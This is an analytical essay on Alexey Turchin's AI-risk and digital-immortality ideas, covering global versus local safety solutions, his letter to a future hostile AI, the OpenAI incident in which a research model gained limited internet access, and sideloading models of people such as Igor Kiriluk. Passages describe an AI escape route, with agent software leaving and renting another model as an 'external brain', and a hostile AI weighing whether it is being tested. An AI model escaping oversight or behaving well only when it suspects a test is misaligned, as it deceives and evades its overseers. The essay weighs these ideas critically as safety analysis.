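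Preventing advanced AI would require a ban that every country obeys. Governments could close the roughly 200 factories that make computer chips, but enough computers to build it may already exist. Turchin and colleagues think a ban might become possible only after a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus that crashes hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants.

Relying on a single AI has a different problem. Its makers would have to plan to stop everyone else, and a foreign government that learned of the plan might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a milder version, an "AI Nanny" somewhat smarter than people, which would watch the world and keep it under control until people knew how to build something better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the problems of making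 a self-improving AI safe.

Their objection applies to most of the global solutions. A police force of AIs, for example, is only as trustworthy as its members, so it needs a local solution first. Turchin and colleagues partly allow for this by looking for local solutions that could spread safely, such as Eric Drexler's proposal for a large collection of specialised AI services with no goals of their own. They also note the counterargument that such tools become more efficient when they act independently, so they may not stay tools. The distinction between local and global solutions is still valuable, because anyone who proposes a way to make AI safe should be able to explain why a careless competitor would adopt it.

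### Whether there are human values to copy

Most local solutions try to align an AI with human values. Turchin doubts that these values exist as a separate thing that an AI could find and copy. He and Denkenberger had already given some of the reasons in their 2018 classification. They suggested that an AI looking for values common to all cultures might arrive at those of tribal societies or even animals, including pleasure in fighting. If it took values from the most popular television series, it might build a world like *Game of Thrones*. If it tried to develop human values further, it might never reach a stable result, or it might settle on those of one group, such as Chinese communists. Turchin has added that human values and attempts at alignment affect each other, which suggests that an AI could alter the values it was trying to measure.

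But people don't need complete and consistent values to agree on a great deal. Almost nobody wants an AI to kill them or lock them up for their own protection. An AI that respected a few such wishes and left other decisions to people would avoid many of the disasters in Turchin's catalogue. Turchin also relies on human values, since the best outcome he and his colleagues describe is an AI that "maximizes human values". His doubts are a good reason not to give an AI a final definition of what is good for people, but they don't show that alignment is impossible.

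### Letters to a future AI

Turchin's last line of defence is to persuade a hostile AI to spare humanity. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* describes a letter he has written to such an AI and regularly updates. He tells it that cooperation with people would help it reach its goals, and that human bodies contain few useful atoms. He also appeals to a "great universal deal" in which minds across the universe look after one another, as parents and children do. To try to disturb the AI's reasoning, he asks how it can be sure it is not in a simulation where people are testing its benevolence, and he poses philosophical problems that might make it stop.

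The simulation argument has the clearest logic. Turchin and colleagues take it from Rolf Nelson, who proposed that humanity commit in advance to a plan for any friendly AI it builds. The friendly AI would simulate the hostile AIs people might have built instead, and switch off any that would not spare humanity. A real hostile AI could not then tell whether it was one of the simulations.

Suppose the AI estimates a chance *p* that it is in a test. It would lose *L* by failing the test and *c* by sparing people in the real world. It should spare them if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. If the AI would lose everything by being switched off and a millionth of that by sparing humanity, a chance of about one in a million that it is in a test is enough.

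Leaving people alive is not always such a small sacrifice for an AI. Turchin told proto.life that the AI most likely to attack people will be a young one, and a young AI has reason to fear them. If sparing them gave it a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, it would do so only if it thought the chance that it was being tested was above about one in eleven. Turchin and colleagues concede that the method would probably work only on an AI that already rules alone, so it is weakest at the early stage, which Turchin fears most.

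The AI might also consider the promise empty, because humanity may never build the friendly AI meant to keep it. Or it might imagine simulators who want something else, such as an AI that obeys its original goal at any cost. Since nobody knows what simulators want, these possibilities could cancel one another out.

Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, told proto.life that Turchin wrongly assumes a program can interpret the letter as a person would. Language models have since greatly weakened this objection, because they can read such a letter and discuss its arguments. But an AI can understand an argument without acting on it, and Holler's other point still holds: an AI that wants to keep growing will not let a philosophical puzzle stop it. If such a puzzle did stop a ruling AI, the result could be the late failure that Turchin and Denkenberger list as a catastrophe.

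Turchin gives his letter a 1 per cent chance of making a powerful hostile AI friendly. Writing it takes very little effort, so even those odds would justify it, provided nobody treats the letter as a substitute for prevention. Paul Shepherd, founder of the company We Build Bots, would rather persuade people now than bargain with AIs later.

Turchin has also suggested warning distant civilisations about the AI that humanity might build. He would aim the message at the Andromeda galaxy, where one signal could cover many stars, and hope that someone there has a very large receiver. He doesn't expect a rescue. He compares the message to shouting through an open window that "a guy, Jack, is in my room" and is about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack can know whether there are police outside.

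Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so any reply would take about five million years to arrive. The threat could influence only an AI that cares about its reputation over such periods and believes that the listeners would side with humans. It might do nothing to restrain a young AI with short-term concerns. A signal could also reach hostile listeners, and Turchin himself warns that aliens may send harmful AI programs to naive civilisations.

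### His forecasts and the OpenAI incident

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger took dates from a survey of AI researchers instead of making their own forecast. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and about 10 per cent of them expected it as early as 2023. Turchin and Denkenberger put an AI that rules the Earth at around 2100. Around 2021, Turchin told proto.life that an AI would most probably not try to destroy humanity within 100 years, but that it could happen in as little as ten. Shepherd called ten years unrealistic.

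By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. No system yet outperforms people at every task, so the 10 per cent who named 2023 were too early. But 2061 now looks late. The laboratories' use of AI in their own research resembles the first stage of young AI, in which people help a system improve itself. Turchin's ten-year minimum has not passed. In his comments on Andromeda he says there are "high chances" that superintelligence will come soon and be misaligned.

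In 2026 Turchin asked whether an incident at OpenAI was really over, probably the one described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since resumed, without live internet access during frontier training, and says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

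Turchin accepts that the model was too large to copy itself elsewhere. He suggests that the software that gives the model its tools and instructions could escape instead and rent another company's model as an "external brain". This fits his view that the main danger lies in prompts and the agents built from them, since a powerful enough prompt might work on almost any model. He doesn't claim that an escape happened, but he argues that people should presume any rogue AI that has reached the internet is still there unless they can prove otherwise, which he considers almost impossible.

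OpenAI's new controls make another escape less likely, but they do not rule out an earlier one. Turchin is right to that extent, and investigators should keep looking after the original system has stopped. But his presumption is flawed as a belief about the world, because if absence is almost impossible to prove, people would have to believe in every suspected escape forever. The escape he imagines would also leave traces, since a program that rents a model needs an account and a way to pay. The company that supplies the model can look for unusual use and cut it off.

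Turchin goes further in another comment. He says a "swarm" of agents at OpenAI was better at hacking than any earlier model, and concludes that it was more intelligent and had improved itself without control. This doesn't follow, because many agents can find more flaws than one just by dividing the work. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed out in 2018 that a narrow AI could be superhuman at finding software vulnerabilities without being able to improve itself.

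## From immortality roadmaps to language-model copies of people

Turchin approaches his own death much as he approaches extinction. He collects every possible way out and puts them in order, with fallbacks in case the best one fails. Between 2012 and 2015 he drew up an "immortality roadmap" with help from Batin and the American futurist Michael Anissimov. It develops the hopeful side of the dilemma in *Futurology*. Plan A is to stay alive until someone defeats ageing. Plan B is cryonics. Plan C is digital immortality, or recording enough about a person for a future AI to reconstruct them. Plan D relies on the size of the universe.

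### Four plans with a common weakness

Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, describes Plan A as life extension until the creation of AI. A treatment that adds ten years may keep someone alive until something better arrives, which Turchin expects to come from a superintelligent AI. Plan A therefore depends on that AI being friendly. It suits young people best, because older people may not live long enough. Poorer people may be unable to afford cryonics, so he recommends that both older and poorer people go directly to Plan C.

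Plan B fails if the company collapses, the law interferes or freezing destroys too much of the brain. *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, which Turchin wrote with Maxim Chernyakov of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, also covers chemical preservation. A brain fixed in plastic needs no liquid nitrogen and could be stored in a time capsule, but cheap chemicals such as formalin seem to damage the connections between neurons.

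Plan D, big-world or quantum immortality, needs no preparation. It is the conjecture that in a large enough universe some continuation of every observer always survives. Someone who dies in a car crash here would live on wherever an identical person survived the same crash. Even if this is true, the most likely way to survive every illness may be to stay old and sick forever. Turchin proposes pursuing the other plans too, because if future AIs reconstruct the dead, a dying person's next experience is more likely to be as a reconstruction than in endless old age.

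Fallbacks work best when they fail for different reasons, but a global catastrophe would make Plans A, B and C all fail. If each plan had a 20 per cent chance of success and they failed independently, someone who pursued all three would have a 49 per cent chance that at least one worked. But if humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving advanced AI, and each plan has a 40 per cent chance of working if humanity survives, each plan's overall chance is still 20 per cent, while the chance that at least one works drops to 39 per cent.

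### Fedorov's task without the atoms

Fedorov thought that reviving the dead would require gathering their atoms. In *You only live twice*, a video talk for a conference of Mormon transhumanists, Turchin (2019) replaces the atoms with information. On this view, death is the loss of the information in the brain's connections, and recovering that information would reverse death. He keeps Fedorov's demand that everybody return, on practical grounds, since a revived person would want her parents back, they would want theirs, and so on.

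Most of the dead left few records, so Turchin proposes that a superintelligent AI simulate all of human history. The AI would gather every trace of the past, including DNA, letters and the memories of the living. The simulated history would start perhaps 5,000 years ago, when written records begin, and the AI would use the evidence to keep it close to what really happened. It would save each person's mind at the moment of death and, when the simulation ended, move everyone to an afterlife that matched their religious expectations. To avoid making people suffer again, it would switch off a person's experience when pain grew too strong and only calculate what they did next.

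Turchin and Chernyakov would fill the remaining gaps at random. Suppose a man was called John Smith, but the records show only that he was either John Smith or John Simpson. The AI lets a quantum event decide, and in half of the resulting worlds it revives Simpson, who never lived in this one. They argue that in a large enough multiverse Simpson did live somewhere, and that an AI there makes the same guess and revives Smith half the time. Overall, each man is revived as often as he would be if both AIs had known his name. This works only if those worlds exist and their AIs act alike without any contact, and even then Smith's widow has an even chance of meeting Simpson instead of her husband.

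The paper attracted press attention mainly because of the power source it proposed. Turchin and Chernyakov think the AI would need much of the Sun's output, collected by a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the star. Dimitropoulos's *Popular Mechanics* article, *A Dyson Sphere Could Bring Humans Back From the Dead, Researchers Say*, presented the sphere as the centre of Plan C. Nerdist's *Dyson Sphere May Be the Key to Human Immortality* repeated the story and noted that the two men had self-published the paper. Readers commenting on Boing Boing's *Scientist proposes new plan to "resurrect" the dead with a Dyson Sphere* joked and compared the plan to science fiction.

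Kelly Smith, a philosopher at Clemson University, told Dimitropoulos that all of humanity would have to work on the sphere for a century without living to benefit. Turchin expects nanorobots to build it, which would largely remove that problem. The physicist Stephen Holler had a better objection. He said nobody can recreate the conditions that formed a person, because most of them, such as one day's bullying at school, left no record. More energy wouldn't help, since many different lives could fit the same surviving evidence.

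The coverage also distorted the paper. Turchin and Chernyakov think cryonics has the best chance because it requires the fewest assumptions, and they place the sphere at a much later stage.

### What to record

The 2018 protocol begins with an estimate of how much a future AI could recover. Turchin estimates that the brain's connections hold about 10¹⁶ bytes of information. Everything a person says and does in 70 years comes to about 2 × 10¹² bytes, 5,000 times less, so no AI could work out the wiring of a brain from behaviour alone. He aims instead for a model that behaves like the person. He cites estimates of 0.1 to 6 gigabytes for conscious memory, much of it trivial or common to everybody. He thinks that 10 megabytes, or about 10,000 pages, would hold most of what matters.

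Turchin chooses those pages by looking for facts that predict behaviour, set the person apart and have some value. The number of a person's fingers predicts a good deal but is the same for nearly everyone. An alarm clock set for 12:01 is predictive and unusual, but nothing would change if it rang at 12:02. A preference for Vermeer over Raphael is worth recording. He rates art highest because it meets all three requirements.

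He divides the work into eight "days", each of which may take longer. The person first collects existing files, orders a DNA test, writes a self-description, takes psychological tests and writes down passing thoughts without censoring them. The later steps are interviews with friends, recordings of brain activity, drawing and a portrait of an ideal self. He advises people to encrypt the results, but not so strongly that the future AI can't read them. The basic version costs about $1,000, mostly in time.

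The effort is worthwhile only if an AI aims to revive people for their own good and can decode the data, but is not so powerful that it could revive them without the data. Turchin lists six conditions: personal identity must survive copying and tolerate errors in the copy, and an AI must appear, be superintelligent, be benevolent and choose to revive the dead. He gives each an even chance and multiplies them to get 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, before allowing for lost files.

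The result depends on how Turchin divides up the question. If he had counted "a benevolent superintelligent AI appears" as one condition, the same method would have given 1 in 16. The conditions also aren't independent, since a benevolent AI is more likely to want to revive people. He knows that Yudkowsky has criticised such chains for producing underestimates, and he suspects that the true chance is higher than 1 per cent. The figure is best read as a judgement that success is unlikely but the chance is perhaps worth $1,000.

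The conditions about identity are the most disputed. Following the British philosopher Derek Parfit, Turchin distinguishes informational identity (how similar two minds are) from observer identity (whether a person's copy will be that same person). He leaves observer identity for a future AI to settle and sets two standards for similarity. The strict standard allows a copy to differ from the original by no more than a person changes overnight, which he puts at roughly 0.1 per cent of their personal data. The mild standard allows as much difference as forgetting the past year would make, provided that both the person and their friends would still recognise the copy. Since people rarely record their last days, he accepts that digital immortality can meet only the mild standard.

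### Sideloading

Language models allowed Turchin to try this without waiting for superintelligence. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) explain how to make a sideload, a model of a person built by giving a large language model a very long description of them and correcting it repeatedly. Roman Sitelew had built a chatbot of himself in 2020. The word "sideload" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die makes a model of himself to help his son.

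They sort the material in a person's mindfile, the collected texts, facts and recordings behind a sideload, into three levels:

- **Core facts**, such as age, birthplace and native language, affect everyday behaviour. They go into the main prompt, where the model can consider all of them in every answer.
- **Long-term memories**, such as the name of a literature teacher, go into a separate file that the software searches when needed. In the main prompt they would come up too often.
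- **Historical facts** are things in the archive that the person has often forgotten. They serve only as a source of new core facts and memories.

The prompt-loader is a general set of instructions that works for any person. It tells the model to act as a superintelligence that can simulate a human being, adds about 30 rules and sets a scene in which Turchin is at home in Moscow after breakfast, answering a friend's messages. The model lists the relevant facts and picks the most important. It then writes his thoughts, his answer, his movements and his surroundings, and rates its confidence out of ten. The scene is an ordinary day because a sideload playing someone newly resurrected produces science-fiction clichés.

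Turchin then questions the sideload and corrects it. If it gets a fact wrong, he adds facts. If it sounds wrong, he adds rules or samples of his own messages. (One early version made him cruder than he is, probably from stereotypes about his age and nationality.) If the answer has the wrong structure, he edits the loader, and he may also restart the model or try another one. After about a month he gave his sideload these scores:

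| Measure | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70% correct | Standard questions about his childhood, friends and work |
| "Vibe" | 20% accurate | His own verdict on each answer, "me or not me", and samples shown to two friends |
| New insights | Almost none | Requests for an interesting tweet, which mostly produced banal ones |
| Level of detail | 10% | About 1,000 pages of memories, out of the 10,000 he thinks he could write |

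These scores are Turchin's own rough judgements of a model of himself. He admits that the score for facts is higher because he knows which questions to expect and has already written the answers. The score for "vibe" may also be too high. He warns that people who talk to their sideload for a long time may start to speak like it, which would make it seem more accurate even if it hadn't improved.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had already run a stronger test. They trained a model on Daniel Dennett's writings and asked people to tell its answers from his. Experts did better than chance, but ordinary readers did not. Turchin and Sitelew cite this experiment but report no comparable test of their own model.

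### The model of Igor Kiriluk

The 2024 definition of a sideload requires corrections from the living person, but Kiriluk, the Moscow organiser whose brain KrioRus holds, had been dead for more than three years when Turchin began to model him. In January 2026 Kiriluk's closest friend, Sergey Kamenev, dreamed that a sideload of Kiriluk had phoned to suggest celebrating his birthday. Turchin took the dream as the signal he had been waiting for.

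In *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026), Turchin describes a mindfile of 4,000 pages, or about 3 million tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. It includes 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific work, and Kiriluk's mother added memories, recordings and photographs. Turchin told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to play Kiriluk, and let it design most of the software. The simulation is set in a virtual garden because Kiriluk had been interested in using technology to create a paradise, and his mother asked for it to include a cat.

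The most detailed description of the system is an overview written by Claude Code, which lists 25 steps for each reply. If a friend asks whether Kiriluk has finished his dissertation, for example, the program loads its memory of past conversations, the relevant parts of the mindfile, and a list of current facts that overrides older material. It may also search the web. It then works out the situation, looks for gaps in its knowledge, and chooses an emotion, a private reflection and a bodily complaint. It may briefly consult a model of Leo Tolstoy or of Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015.

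Next the program places Kiriluk and the cat in the garden, decides whether Kiriluk wants to answer, removes anything he has repeated too often and adds his current plans. Claude plans the reply, Google's Gemini writes it and Claude edits it, because Claude alone wrote too neatly and Gemini alone drifted out of character. Finally the program makes a picture of the scene and saves what it has learned.

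The overview also reports more than 740 conversation sessions, 1,098 pictures, 12 documents written without prompting and no complete crash in the first 22 days, from 2 to 23 February. These figures need checking, because others in the overview conflict with Turchin's account. It says a full reply takes 15 to 30 seconds, but he says three to five minutes. It also lists the mindfile as 4.2 megabytes, which is too small for 3 million tokens of Russian text. The running system may use a condensed version, since the overview lists summaries of chats rather than full chats.

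Turchin puts the cost at $100 a month for Claude Code and $10 to $20 for pictures. He has to correct errors every day, and the model often forgets things and keeps returning to the unfinished dissertation. Kamenev found that the model reproduced his friend's style, slang and interests "with high accuracy", and a few other close friends "feel him" in it. Others reacted badly, which Turchin attributes mostly to their Christianity or their views on consciousness. Kamenev knew Kiriluk well enough to judge, but the project began with Kamenev's own dream, so a blind test with real and generated messages would be more convincing.

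### Whether the person survives

Sideloading doesn't meet the standards Turchin set in 2018, although he and Sitelew call it the only technology for immortality that "actually works as of 2024". Even the mild standard requires that he would recognise the copy as himself, and he gave his sideload only 20 per cent for resemblance. Turchin and Sitelew concede that sideloading would score lower than every other method except cloning on whether the result "will be me". They have a better case when they describe a sideload as a tested record that a future AI could use as a starting point.

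A reader of the Kiriluk post questioned whether such a model has any experiences. The reader argued that Balzac could drink coffee and think about his sentences while describing a character weeping over his dead lover, because writing about grief takes much less than feeling it. A language model learns to produce the same words with even less, and the feeling may disappear altogether. The same could happen to a scanned brain if engineers kept simplifying the software and checked only its answers.

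According to the overview, the program behind Kiriluk's model picks his bodily complaints by a weighted random draw, then blocks each one for a while to avoid repetition. An itch appears in the model's output because the software drew it. This makes the model's reports worthless as evidence that it feels anything, though it doesn't prove that no language model could.

Turchin agrees that a sideload's reports of emotion are not evidence of feeling, but he replies that the sideload is a pair, a chatbot and a living person, and that the person "donates" the capacity for experience through empathy. He compares this to a patient who transfers feelings onto a psychoanalyst, and to Flaubert, who reportedly tasted arsenic while he wrote Emma Bovary's suicide. But it was Flaubert who had that experience, not his character. In the same way, if the user supplies the experience, it belongs to the user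 and not to Kiriluk. Turchin's plan to spare simulated people pain also assumes that a computer can work out how a person would behave without anyone feeling that pain.

Even a conscious copy might not be the same person. Holler told Dimitropoulos that a copy is you only until the moment of copying and then becomes someone else. Smith doubted that he would take much comfort in the eternal survival of a copy that was 80 per cent like him. Turchin replies that people change anyway: he has lost most of his childhood memories, yet he is still the person who had that childhood. But a child grows into only one adult, whereas anyone can use the files Turchin has put online to run several copies of him while he is alive. They can't all be the one observer whose survival he wants. Someone who cares only about similarity could accept several copies as Turchin, but they would have to be much more like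 him.

Turchin's distinction between "immortality-for-me" and "immortality-for-other" fits the Kiriluk model better. Immortality-for-other requires only that friends and relatives recognise the person. The model may partly achieve this, but it does not make Kiriluk himself immortal.

### Consent and the bereaved

Turchin has permission from Kiriluk's mother, who holds the rights to his data, and assumes that Kiriluk would have agreed. This is a reasonable assumption about a committed transhumanist who had his brain frozen. It is less certain that he would have agreed to every detail, because the model has published a post in his name that discusses his illnesses, and the archive presumably contains messages from people who never agreed to take part. A model's own agreement does not strengthen the case for consent, because the model is imitating a person. Turchin's sideload, for example, consented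 to further experiments that Turchin himself wanted.

Turchin says that most parents oppose such projects and that Kiriluk's mother was the first to agree to one. According to the overview, she treats the model as her son. One reader found this extreme and would not encourage it. Turchin answered that he had expected a strong emotional reaction, that this was not bad in itself, and that he could say no more about her. Without her own account, outsiders cannot tell whether the model comforts her or makes it harder to grieve.

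The risk of losing someone a second time is easier to judge. Mazurenko's friend Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot of him in 2016, and it disappeared when her company, Replika, switched to virtual girlfriends. Turchin and Sitelew cite this case as a warning against making people go through a death again. They recommend publishing the files, because the data from all six open projects on their list of 25 were still available in 2024, while most of the closed projects were lost or likely to be. Publishing the files would do little for Kiriluk's mother, because they contain her son's private messages, and the model she talks to would still need two companies' AI systems and Turchin's daily repairs.
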